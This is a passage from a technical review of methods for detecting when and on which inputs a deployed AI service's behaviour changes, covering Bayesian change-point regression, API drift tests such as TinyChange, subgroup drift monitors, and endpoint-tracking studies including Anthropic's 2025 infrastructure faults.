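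A request log is most likely to violate assumption A6. If the provider changes the model version only at an update, the version is constant within each segment, and no regression can separate its effect from the intercept. A client that joins after the change has the same problem, since its column contains only zeros before then. As written, A6 must hold for any large subset of requests. No yes-or-no feature could satisfy this, because a feature that marks prompts as short or long, for example, never varies among the short prompts. The proof only needs A6 to hold for stretches of requests between two dates.

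The model also assumes independent, normally distributed noise. The theorems still hold if the noise variance differs between segments, which is useful if an update makes scores more erratic. The theorems do not cover dependent requests or yes-or-no outcomes.

The theorems about features need still more. They cite a seventh assumption, A7, which the paper never states. The theorems that cover all sets of features at once also require the prior inclusion probability to fall faster than any power of 1/*n*, according to

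−log P(*z*ⱼ = 1) ∼ (log *n*)^(1 + α), with α > 0

where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between fixed bounds. If that ratio is 1 and α is 0.1, the prior probability for 10,000 requests is about 1 in 100,000. The default of Datta and colleagues for 20 features is 0.38. An operator who wanted the theorem's protection against false features would need a far more sceptical prior, which would also make real effects harder to detect in a short log.

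### One indicator for the whole series

Guha and Datta's abstract describes a set of active features that can vary between segments, but the prior in their paper has only one inclusion indicator *z*ⱼ per feature for the whole series. If prompt length matters only after a server update, this model can include it in every segment and estimate a coefficient near zero before the update, but it can't exclude it from just the segment before the update.

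The proof has the same restriction. One step defines δ as the smallest absolute value of any active feature's true coefficient in any segment, and requires δ to be above zero. For the server fault, the coefficient on length is zero before the update, so δ is zero and the step fails. The step could probably be repaired, because a model without length would still fit the requests after the update badly. Even then, the theorem would establish only that the model finds every feature that matters somewhere in the log, not that it assigns each feature to the right segments, which an operator needs to know.

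If the true dates were known, each segment would be an ordinary regression. *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) proves that, under conditions on the features and the size of the model, the posterior for the inclusion indicators concentrates on the true set of features as data accumulate. The proof covers a family of regressions that includes logistic regression, but its model has no change points. A complete proof would have to combine such a result with the theorem about dates and show that small errors in the dates don't affect which features are selected.

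### Theory for yes/no outcomes

*Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting* (Arpino and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies change points in generalized linear models, including logistic regression. Its method fits one regression for each possible segment, using the whole log each time and weighting each request by the prior probability that it belongs to that segment. For example, if there is exactly one change point and every position is equally likely, a request a quarter of the way through the log gets a weight of 0.75 in the first segment's regression and 0.25 in the second's. The method then searches for the split at which the two regressions together best fit the outcomes.

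The theory assumes that the numbers of observations and features grow in proportion. The error in an estimated change date, as a share of the log's length, then doesn't shrink to zero, but Arpino and Venkataramanan derive equations that predict its size. They also compute a posterior over change points from the fitted regressions, and prove that it converges to the posterior implied by the limiting equations.

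These results require the observations to be independent and the features to be jointly normal, though the features may be correlated with each other. The change points must fall at fixed fractions of the log. The proofs also require the outcome to respond smoothly to the features. Logistic regression doesn't strictly qualify, because a yes-or-no outcome jumps from 0 to 1. According to a footnote, a smoothed version of the model closes this gap, but the paper omits the details. The logistic estimates must also exist, and they may not when the log has too few observations per feature.

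Many features in a request log are yes-or-no, and some are rare, so the normality assumption is clearly wrong for them. The predictions may still hold approximately, but nobody has shown this for such logs. The theory also gives no inclusion probabilities, because the method it covers does not select features.

Arpino and Venkataramanan tested yes-or-no outcomes in simulations with 200 features, 600 observations and two change points. They added a penalty that favours small coefficients, which their theory doesn't yet cover. The average estimate of the number of changes was close to two once the effects were strong enough to give the log odds a standard deviation of about 7. A competing method always reported three. At that strength, the features make one outcome more than 95% likely for about two-thirds of observations. About half of the simulated outcomes are also positive, whereas errors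 on a working service are rare and hard to predict.

They also analysed the medical records of 1,700 heart attack patients, using 111 features per patient to predict whether the patient had chronic heart failure. They ordered the patients by age, so a change point is an age at which the features start to predict heart failure differently. With a prior probability of 50%, the posterior probability of a change was 99.2%, with the most likely ages between 75 and 92 and a peak at 81. This result fits earlier medical studies, which found that older heart-failure patients are more often women and have fewer risk factors, but the true change point, if there is one, is unknown.

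### Simulations of the joint model

Datta and colleagues provide the most direct test of finding change dates and features together. Each of their simulated series has 200 observations, 250 or 500 features, and independent noise with a variance of 1. Three features have coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2, which all change sign at a single change point. The change comes after observation 50, 100 or 150, and the features follow one of two correlation patterns, which makes twelve settings.

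With the shrinking-and-diffusing prior (the spike-and-slab prior of Narisetty and He), every estimated change point was within one observation of the true one. No 95% interval was wider than three observations. In every setting, the model selected exactly the right three features in both segments.

The Bayesian lasso also found the dates, with errors of less than one observation, but it missed at least one real feature in seven of the twelve settings. All the misses were in segments with only 50 observations, and once it found none of the three features in such a segment. It also selected up to two irrelevant features in a segment. The group lasso, which correctly assumed that the same features matter before and after a change, missed a feature in only one setting.

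These results are impressive, but the data were easy. Predictions that use the wrong segment's coefficients miss by about nine or ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so a single misplaced observation usually stands out. The prior also ruled out a change in the first or last 20 observations, and a recent fault would be in the last 20. Datta and colleagues report one estimate per setting without averaging over repeated data sets, so the results don't show how often the method fails.

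Their design with two change points is closer to a server fault, because new features start to matter while old effects stay the same. One feature has a coefficient of 3 throughout. Another appears at the first change with a coefficient of 1.5, and a third appears at the second with a coefficient of 2. The published table contains an apparent copying error, since two of its four rows, for different settings, are identical in every digit. The other two rows give these estimates:

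| True change points | Estimates with 250 features | Estimates with 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 and 100.5 | 50.8 and 101.5 | 47.2 and 102.1 |
| 50.5 and 150.5 | 50.5 and 148.6 | 50.4 and 147.4 |
| 100.5 and 150.5 | 100.6 and 150.1 | 101.5 and 146.2 |

The errors now reach four observations, and the widest interval covers 11. Eleven of the twelve intervals contain the true position, which is about what 95% intervals should achieve. The model again selected the right features everywhere. However, one coefficient, the effect of the new feature in the middle segment, did not fall comfortably within its interval. For a server fault, an operator would most want to know this coefficient, since it measures how much worse the system has become on the affected requests.

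Guha and Datta simulated 250 observations with 250 features and two changes. About 93% of the posterior draws had the right number of segments, and almost 90% had the right set of features. Some of these features mattered in only one segment, but the reported set covers the whole series, consistent with the model's single indicator per feature. The intercept also dropped by 2 at the first change and by 3.5 at the second, so the changes were visible in the average outcome, whereas the average barely moves in the server fault.

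In another simulation, each outcome depended partly on the previous one, with a coefficient of 0.5. The model recovered both dates and the right features. It had the previous outcome available as a feature and gave it an inclusion probability of 1, so this simulation tests only a kind of dependence that the model already allows for.

Wang and colleagues' method trains a classifier to tell segments apart. They simulated 100 series for each type of change and compared their method with several others on the adjusted Rand index. In their hardest design, the averages changed at one date and the correlations at another. Their method scored 0.95 when given the number of changes, but only 0.63 when it had to estimate that number. *changeforest*, which uses random forests, scored 0.97 without being given the number. Wang and colleagues suggest that *changeforest* may be the better choice for someone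 who only wants accurate dates, while their method also gives uncertainty estimates and coefficients.

### Minnesota house prices

Datta and colleagues applied their model to an index of Minnesota house prices over 93 quarters, from 1991 to 2014. The regression has 22 predictors: an intercept, the previous quarter's index, consumer prices, unemployment, temperature, precipitation and the share prices of 16 companies. They fitted the model with zero, one and two change points. A lower DIC, the score introduced earlier, is better. They calculated the prediction error on three later quarters that they had held back.

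| Change points | DIC | Prediction error | Estimated dates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 286.6 | 66.7 | |
| One | 249.6 | 14.2 | 2008Q4 (2008Q2 to 2009Q1) |
| Two | 269.1 | 15.0 | 2006Q2 (2005Q4 to 2007Q3) and 2011Q1 (2010Q4 to 2011Q2) |

Both scores strongly favour at least one change, and Datta and colleagues chose the model with one change. The date of that change matches the financial crisis. But the estimated dates depend heavily on the assumed number of changes. None of the three intervals overlap, so a date that looks almost certain under one assumption is very unlikely under the other. The intervals don't account for uncertainty about the number of changes.

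If the relationship had jumped twice and stayed constant in between, a model with one change point would normally place it near one of the jumps. Here the single change point falls between the two. The relationship may have changed gradually, or the series may be too short to tell. An operator who sees dates move like this should examine the results for each plausible number of changes before linking any date to a particular update.

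The selected features also call for caution. The previous quarter's index and precipitation passed the one-half rule in both segments, while the shares of 3M, Medtronic and Xcel Energy passed it only after 2008. General Mills had a probability of 0.498 before the change, just under the threshold, yet the published coefficient table marks it as selected.

The two lists suggest that three share prices had begun to matter, but the coefficients are weaker evidence of this. The 95% interval for Medtronic's coefficient is −0.02 to 0.17 before the change and −0.07 to 1.67 after it. The intervals for the other two companies also overlap, and all three include zero in the second segment. That segment has only about 23 quarters for 22 coefficients, and share prices that trend up or down can track house prices by coincidence. The clearest change is in the coefficient on the previous quarter's index,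 which fell from 1.03 to 0.76. Its intervals do not overlap, yet this feature is on both lists.

### Other economic and crime data

Methods also disagree about the number and dates of changes in other real series. Wang and colleagues analysed 158 weekly networks of correlations between the shares in the Dow Jones index, from 2007 to early 2010. The posterior for the number of changes was spread over several values, and they used the most probable, three. The resulting dates in 2008 and 2009 fall within about two weeks of the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the market's low point. On the same data, one competing method found two changes, another found six, and three found none, including *changeforest*, which had been the most accurate in several of the simulations.

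Arpino and Venkataramanan looked for changes in a model that forecasts US industrial production, using 733 months of data and 114 features. They found changes in January 1982 and September 2008. McScan, a method that doesn't assume sparse coefficients, had found changes in February 1974, May 2010 and May 2019. They call their two dates comparable to McScan's first two, but January 1982 is almost eight years after February 1974. Economic history has so many well-known events that a plausible explanation for a date is weak evidence that the date is right.

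Guha and Datta applied their approach to weekly data from 2017 on burglaries and break-ins in Little Rock, Arkansas. They used the version without features, so the analysis doesn't test feature selection. The change dates they found mostly agreed with those from a standard non-Bayesian method, but a related Bayesian method found no change. They call the analysis exploratory because nobody knows whether the crime rate really changed that year.

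### How the simulated data differ from a request log

The simulated changes are much stronger than most faults in a live service would be. The two can be compared by *D*, the evidence per observation used earlier to work out detection delays.

| Change | *D* per observation |
|---|---|
| Three coefficients change sign, in the simulations of Datta and colleagues | 43 to 58 |
| One feature starts to matter with a coefficient of 1.5, in the same paper | 1.1 |
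| The error rate on long prompts, a fifth of requests, rises from 5% to 15% | 0.014 |

By this measure, 50 observations after the weaker simulated change carry as much evidence as about 4,000 requests after the fault. The estimated date of the change will also be less precise. In the worked example, many positions near the true one fit almost as well, so an operator should expect an error of up to a few hundred requests.

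These tests also include no rare features. Every simulated feature is continuous and varies from one observation to the next. A feature that marks 0.8% of requests would appear in only one or two of 200 observations. If those were all on the same side of the change, the data could not show whether the feature's effect had changed, and the answer would come almost entirely from the prior.

Datta and colleagues simulated only continuous outcomes, as did Guha and Datta, so the spike-and-slab model for yes-or-no outcomes has no comparable test. The simulations also provide little evidence about dependence between requests. When outcomes depended on earlier ones, the model received the previous outcome as a feature, so no simulation tested a fitted model that ignored dependence present in the data.

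## Experiments with known shifts

None of the simulations of the joint model involve an AI system, but researchers have tested other methods on AI systems with known shifts. They usually created the shift themselves, for example by altering a model's weights or corrupting the records of a chosen group, so they could check each method's answer. Dolin and colleagues treat detecting a shift, measuring the loss of performance and identifying the affected groups as separate tests, and they call the last an open problem. Most of the methods below likewise address either the time of a change or the inputs it affects.

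### Detecting that a model has changed

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built TinyChange, a benchmark that turns one open model into 58 altered variants. It trains some variants for between 1 and 512 extra steps, removes a fraction of the weights from others, and adds random noise to the weights of the rest. The extra training uses real conversations with GPT-4, so its effect on a similar model is subtle. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants.

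Their detection method uses log probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and repeats this several times. The numbers vary slightly even if the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages:

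*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(before) − *ā*ᵢ(after)|

Here *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i*, and *n* is the number of different tokens returned. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, *S* is 0.16. To judge whether that is unusual, the method pools all the samples, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes *S* for each split. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the observed *S*.

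Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and a test that compares samples of generated text. The AUC here is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a higher score than a test on the original.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
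| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. They were also much more sensitive to the removal of weights, reaching an AUC of 0.9 when the model had lost about one weight in 1,000, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and one in two for the sampled text. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to a model. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

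A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Hourly testing means 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 88 false alarms a year. The AUC averages performance over all false-alarm rates, including rates that no operator would accept.

The method also can't show which inputs a change affects, because every test uses the same prompt and so no input feature varies. The one-letter prompt "x" is enough to detect these changes because training, removing weights and adding noise all alter weights that the model uses for every prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the AUC for the shortest and longest differed by only about 0.01. But if a server fault affected only long prompts, the answers to "x" would stay the same and the test would miss it.

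These experiments also have no timeline, because each test draws ten outputs at random from 10,000 stored for the original model and ten from 10,000 stored for a variant. In a live service, a positive result would place the change between two rounds of sampling. Chauvin and colleagues have tracked 189 live endpoints in this way. The random splits rely on samples from an unchanged model being interchangeable, which may not hold if the server's load varies over the day.

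### Detecting changes from tokens alone

Many services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only the output tokens, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, a model should always give its most likely token, but when there is a tie, tiny numerical differences decide which token appears. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the same token appears every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they are not.

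To find border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one distinct answer. Between 105 and 1,182 of the 20,000 prompts qualified for each model. To check for a change, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with 50 stored answers per prompt. It uses several prompts because three answers to one prompt are weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time.

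On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best other token-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The new method scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of ordinary training. The 0.9 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.915, because the extended benchmark includes weaker changes. Testing with log probabilities still did slightly better in the same experiments.

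The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent. The method chooses border inputs because they are sensitive to change, and they may not resemble what users send. If three of the five showed a change, an operator would learn that the model had changed, but not which user requests it now handled worse.

Other methods examine longer outputs. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues told several OpenAI models apart by comparing features of their text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. These features might show how a model's writing has changed, but they don't identify the affected requests because they describe only outputs. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares scores for a chosen behaviour as they arrive. Its limit on false positives holds however often the auditor checks, which avoids the problem of repeated hourly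 tests. The auditor can also set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. This method doesn't identify affected inputs either, because it tests the overall distribution of scores.

### Finding the affected group

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, describe an early subgroup monitor called DriftInspector. It lists every combination of recorded properties shared by at least 1% of the training data, then compares each group's accuracy in a reference window and a current window:

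*t* = |*μ*_ref − *μ*_cur| / √(*v*_ref + *v*_cur)

Here *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance of the group's accuracy under a flat prior, the same prior as in the worked example for error rates. The monitor raises an alarm if *t* exceeds 5 for any group.

Giobergia and colleagues tested DriftInspector by flipping the labels for a random group in census data and by blurring the photographs of a random group of people. The census data contained 192,099 groups and the photographs 26,597. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the shifts in the census data and 1.8% of those in the photographs, with false-alarm rates of 1.6% and zero. DDM, a standard monitor of overall accuracy, missed 25.3% and 12.1%. DriftInspector did better because it caught more of the shifts that affected small groups.

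Identifying the right group was harder. In one run they blurred photographs that shared four labels, and the monitor ranked that group 17th. Many of the groups above it had the same four labels plus one or more others. As with the separate charts described earlier, one shift raises the scores of many overlapping groups, and the monitor can't determine which description is best.

The experiment wasn't designed to test how well the time of a shift can be estimated. The corruption built up gradually over ten batches, but the experiment compared windows from before and after this build-up. Shuffling the data for each run also removed any dependence between neighbouring records.

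Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, go further with a method called SHIFT, which also looks for an explanation. It compares two data sets, such as records from two hospitals, and splits the rise in a group's average loss into two parts:

E₁[loss | *A*] − E₀[loss | *A*] = E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*] + (E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*])

*A* is the group, and 0 and 1 denote the old and new data. *Z* is the expected loss for a case with given features. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, *Z* is the error rate. The first part on the right-hand side measures behaviour change and the second measures input shift. In the earlier example of a new customer with long documents, the first part is zero for requests as a whole and the second is 2.4 percentage points.

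SHIFT tests each part separately. The null hypothesis is that no group above a chosen minimum size has had a loss greater than a chosen tolerance. SHIFT uses some of the data to find the most suspicious group, then tests that group on the rest. This prevents a group from looking bad in the test merely because chance made it look worst in the data used to find it. The two portions must be independent, but in a request log, turns from the same conversation could end up in both.

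If the first test finds a problem, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate set of variables, the null hypothesis is that a shift involving only those variables explains the loss in every group, to within the tolerance. SHIFT flags the candidates for which it can't reject this hypothesis. If the true explanation is among the candidates tested, SHIFT fails to flag it at most 5% of the time in large samples. But with little data it can reject almost none of the hypotheses, so a flag may only mean that the evidence is weak. By contrast, a feature needs positive evidence to get a high inclusion probability.

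In simulations with 8,000 cases on each side of the shift, SHIFT detected a behaviour change in a small group 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests for distribution shifts. It detected an input shift 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the best competing method. In a separate simulation where two variables changed but only one mattered, SHIFT flagged the one that mattered.

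Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to real data, where they knew that the population had changed but not why accuracy had fallen. They trained one model on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance, then used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana data, in which a changed relation between features and outcome had lowered accuracy by 19.4%. It flagged demographics out of five categories of variables.

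Updating the model only for that group and those variables raised its overall AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining it for everyone on all variables gave 73.0%. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so this result only modestly supports the explanation.

The second case gives stronger confirmation. A model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. SHIFT's leading explanation was the number of emergency visits, which it flagged for both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records differently. After they corrected the variable, the test for input shift was no longer significant.

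In these cases only the data changed, not the models, whereas a provider's update changes the system itself. SHIFT could handle both kinds of change because it uses only losses, but someone must first supply the "before" and "after" data. As in the earlier twenty-day example, a split at the wrong date would weaken the signal.

### Estimating the date and the inputs together

The betting monitor of Zhou and colleagues needs no such split. At each step it estimates when a shift began and trains a classifier to separate the observations before that date from those after it. It then bets that the next observation will look like the later ones. In the recursion for *M*ₜ given earlier, the factor becomes

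*L*ₜ = 1 + 0.5 × (classifier's score for the new observation − average score of the calibration cases)

If the new observation scores 0.9 and the calibration cases average 0.4, the factor is 1.25. If it scores 0.1, the factor is 0.85.

One version of the monitor builds its own features. A language model extracts key phrases from each observation, an algorithm groups them into topics, and the language model turns the topics that shifted most into yes-or-no questions. These questions are the readable concepts on which the monitor bets. It chooses the date and a set of up to four concepts that together maximise

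(number before × number after / total) × Σⱼ (difference in the average answer to question *j*)² − number of concepts

This resembles the joint model because it scores dates and features together and penalizes each extra feature, but the penalty is small. If the answers are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, a concept is selected once its average has moved by more than one standard error. In the earlier example with 20 features, the spike-and-slab prior required about 3.4 standard errors. The monitor also keeps only the best combination and doesn't measure how close the alternatives came.

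Zhou and colleagues compared the concept monitor with a monitor based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text or image), an ensemble of the two, and several monitors that check for a fixed kind of shift. In the first two data sets below, they created the shift by changing how often a particular attribute appeared.

| Data | What changed | Share before and after | Fastest monitors | Lower limit on average delay |
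|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience | 52% to 88% | Concepts, then ensemble | 19 reviews |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills | 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concepts | 10 photographs |
| Bird photographs | White crowns | 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concepts | 6 photographs |
| Notes from a clinical AI scribe | Model update | Unknown | Ensemble and embeddings | Unknown |

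The last column uses the earlier formula, log(1/*a*)/*D*, with an average run length of 300, to approximate the delay for a monitor that knew the attribute and its frequencies in advance. The real monitors didn't know these, so they took longer. On the restaurant reviews, the concept monitor was only slightly slower than a benchmark that knew the true direction of the shift. For the earlier fault that raises the error rate on long prompts from 5% to 15%, the same formula gives a delay of about 400 requests. Only 300 observations followed each shift in the review and bird streams, so these experiments don't show how the monitor would perform on a fault of that size.

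A fixed monitor given a written description of the correct shift was surprisingly slow to detect it in the reviews, apparently because the description poorly matched how embeddings represent ambience. This supports learning the shift from the data, even when an operator can guess what might change.

### False alarms and recovered concepts

To check the false-alarm rate, Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,000 streams without a change for each setting. With 30 calibration cases, the average run length was at least as long as intended, even for a target of 10,000 observations. With ten cases, it fell short of that target. The embedding monitor also met its targets on real reviews and photographs without a shift. To save money, they didn't run the concept monitor on these streams, but argued that its design gives it the same protection against false alarms.

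The result for 30 cases is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. If 17% of normal cases have some property, there is a 23% chance that three or fewer of the 30 calibration cases will have it. A monitor betting on that property would compare new cases with a baseline that was too low, and its winnings would tend to grow even if nothing had changed.

The targets in these experiments were also much lower than a busy service needs. Their range included an average of 300 requests between false alarms. At 10,000 requests a day, a monitor that only just met that target would raise about 33 false alarms a day.

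The concept monitor usually found the right attribute. On the reviews, it quickly learned to check whether the text mentioned the restaurant's ambience or atmosphere. It also learned the right concept in most of the bird streams, although for white crowns it sometimes checked for dark crowns instead, which reveals the same shift in reverse. Zhou and colleagues give no recovery rate, and they score the monitor on its detection delay rather than on the accuracy of its estimated date for the shift.

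The scribe data are closer to real monitoring. The vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Each observation was a set of differences between the scribe's draft and the note the clinician signed. Zhou and colleagues had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after.

The monitor ended with four concepts in each of 18 streams, or 72 in total. Of these, 46 concerned unneeded content, and the share of notes with such a concept fell on average from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists had also reported that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an independent check, because a language model sorted the concepts into themes, and Zhou and colleagues had based two of the three themes on the clinicians' reports and the vendor's stated aims. The streams also reused the same 190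 notes from after the update, so similar results across streams are unsurprising.

All the streams used random draws from a "before" pool and an "after" pool. This matches the monitor's assumption of independence, but it removes the original order and breaks up any run of notes by one clinician. The change also came early. In the scribe streams, the monitor gathered data for 75 observations before it placed any bets, and the shift came 25 observations later. An operator might wait months for a real fault.

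The experiments test whether the monitor can detect changes in how common a property is. The reviews and photographs contain input shifts, and the scribe data combine changes in the drafts with changes in how clinicians edit them. None of the experiments tests whether the monitor can find an error rate that rises only on certain inputs. In principle, it could do so with a concept such as "the prompt is long and the answer is wrong", which would work like the product columns described earlier.

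Cost is another constraint. The typical scribe stream cost $13.59 in calls to a small language model, or about five cents per note. At that rate, 10,000 requests a day would cost more than $500 a day.

### How the methods compare

The table sets these methods beside the joint model of Datta and colleagues.

| Method | Does it find the time? | Does it find the inputs? | Uncertainty | Were observations independent? |
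|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Only to between two samples | No | *p*-value for any change | Yes, random draws from stored outputs |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Only to between two samples | No | Score compared with a threshold | Assumed in the theory |
| Giobergia and colleagues, DriftInspector | Only to within a window | Yes, a ranking of groups | *t*-statistic for each group | Yes, shuffled records |
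| Singh and colleagues, SHIFT | No, the user supplies the split | Yes, groups and variables | *p*-values | Yes in the simulations |
| Zhou and colleagues, betting | Yes, one estimated date | Yes, up to four concepts | False-alarm control, but no probabilities for dates or concepts | Yes, random draws from two pools |
| Datta and colleagues, joint model | Yes | Yes, separately for each segment | Probabilities for dates and features | Yes, simulated rows and noise |

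The joint model would also give probabilities for the possible dates and features. A betting monitor might estimate that a shift began on Tuesday and involved prompt length. The joint model could give a 60% probability for Tuesday and 30% for Wednesday, and show that prompt length and client explained the shift almost equally well. Datta and colleagues point out that a relationship can change over a range of dates, which a single estimate represents badly. Because the joint model predicts outcomes from features, it can also be used to look for a behaviour change while the mix of requests is shifting.

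No experiment has yet shown that the joint model's probabilities can be trusted on an AI system. Yang and colleagues obtained posterior probabilities for the dates of shifts in AI traffic, but their analysis did not include features, and they did not know the true dates. The betting monitor has already found known shifts in real text and images. It can also construct features that nobody had recorded, whereas the joint model can only choose among the columns in the log.

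TinyChange would be a poor test of the joint model, because its changes affect the whole AI model and show up on almost any prompt. A better experiment would take a real request log, keep the requests in order, and raise the error rate on one kind of request from a chosen moment. Researchers could repeat this with different faults and check whether the 95% intervals contained the true date about 95% of the time, and whether about 90% of the features with a 90% inclusion probability were involved. Running SHIFT and the betting monitor on the same logs would show whether the joint model's extra detail makes detection slower or less reliable.

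An operator could also use concepts proposed by a language model as features in the joint model. But if the language model chose them because they appeared to shift in the same log, the inclusion probabilities would be too high, since the prior wouldn't account for the concepts the language model rejected. The operator could avoid this by choosing the concepts from one set of requests and fitting the joint model to another, independent set.

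## Records from live AI services

Outside researchers can often tell that a live service has changed, but they seldom learn what changed. Companies sometimes disclose the cause and dates of a fault afterwards, but not the log of requests.

### Hourly tracking from outside

Chauvin and colleagues applied their log-probability test to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which 10 providers serve their models. They sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They followed each endpoint for about 12 weeks on average.

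For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, about a day on each side. They flagged a change when the test statistic *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over a window of 100 samples. An *S* of 1 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less probable, which is a large shift. They chose a strict rule because they had no true change dates to check the alarms against. The rule probably misses many of the small changes that the same statistic detected in TinyChange.

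| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Changes | Endpoints | Total tracking time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
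| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The differences between providers are less certain than they look. If changes arrive at random, nine changes in 4.1 years fit any true rate from about 1 to 4.2 a year, and none in 6.9 years fits any rate up to about 0.5. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were fewer than 37 separate events.

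Even so, these rates could help an operator choose a prior for the change-point model. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of a change in any given week is about 1.6%. The Bayes factor would have to be about 540 for the posterior probability of a change that week to reach 90%. At the Fireworks rate, it would have to be about 200.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 flagged changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. At least one change, on a Chutes endpoint, may have been harmless. The text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text.

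Chauvin and colleagues used the border-input method to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, and counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The higher rate may reflect a more sensitive test or a different choice of endpoints. One of the eight changes is confirmed by the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which on 29 January began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Two more changes, on other providers' endpoints, may be related to a similar switch that Together AI had announced for a DeepSeek model.

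Across the two studies, one change in 45 has a confirmed cause, and none has a list of affected inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which describes a similar tool called Stability Monitor, reports large differences in stability between providers of the same model and within single providers. An operator who buys a model from several providers should therefore record which one handled each request.

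### The Claude faults of 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. The dates and causes here come mainly from an unofficial summary of the company's report, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models | Dates | Affected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Requests sent to servers set up for longer prompts |
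| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | Some requests on TPUs, Google's AI chips |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 August to 4 September (Haiku), until 12 September (Opus 3) | Some requests on TPUs, depending partly on batch size |

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it much more common. It reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and errors from one user were not independent. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message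 misrouted. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.)

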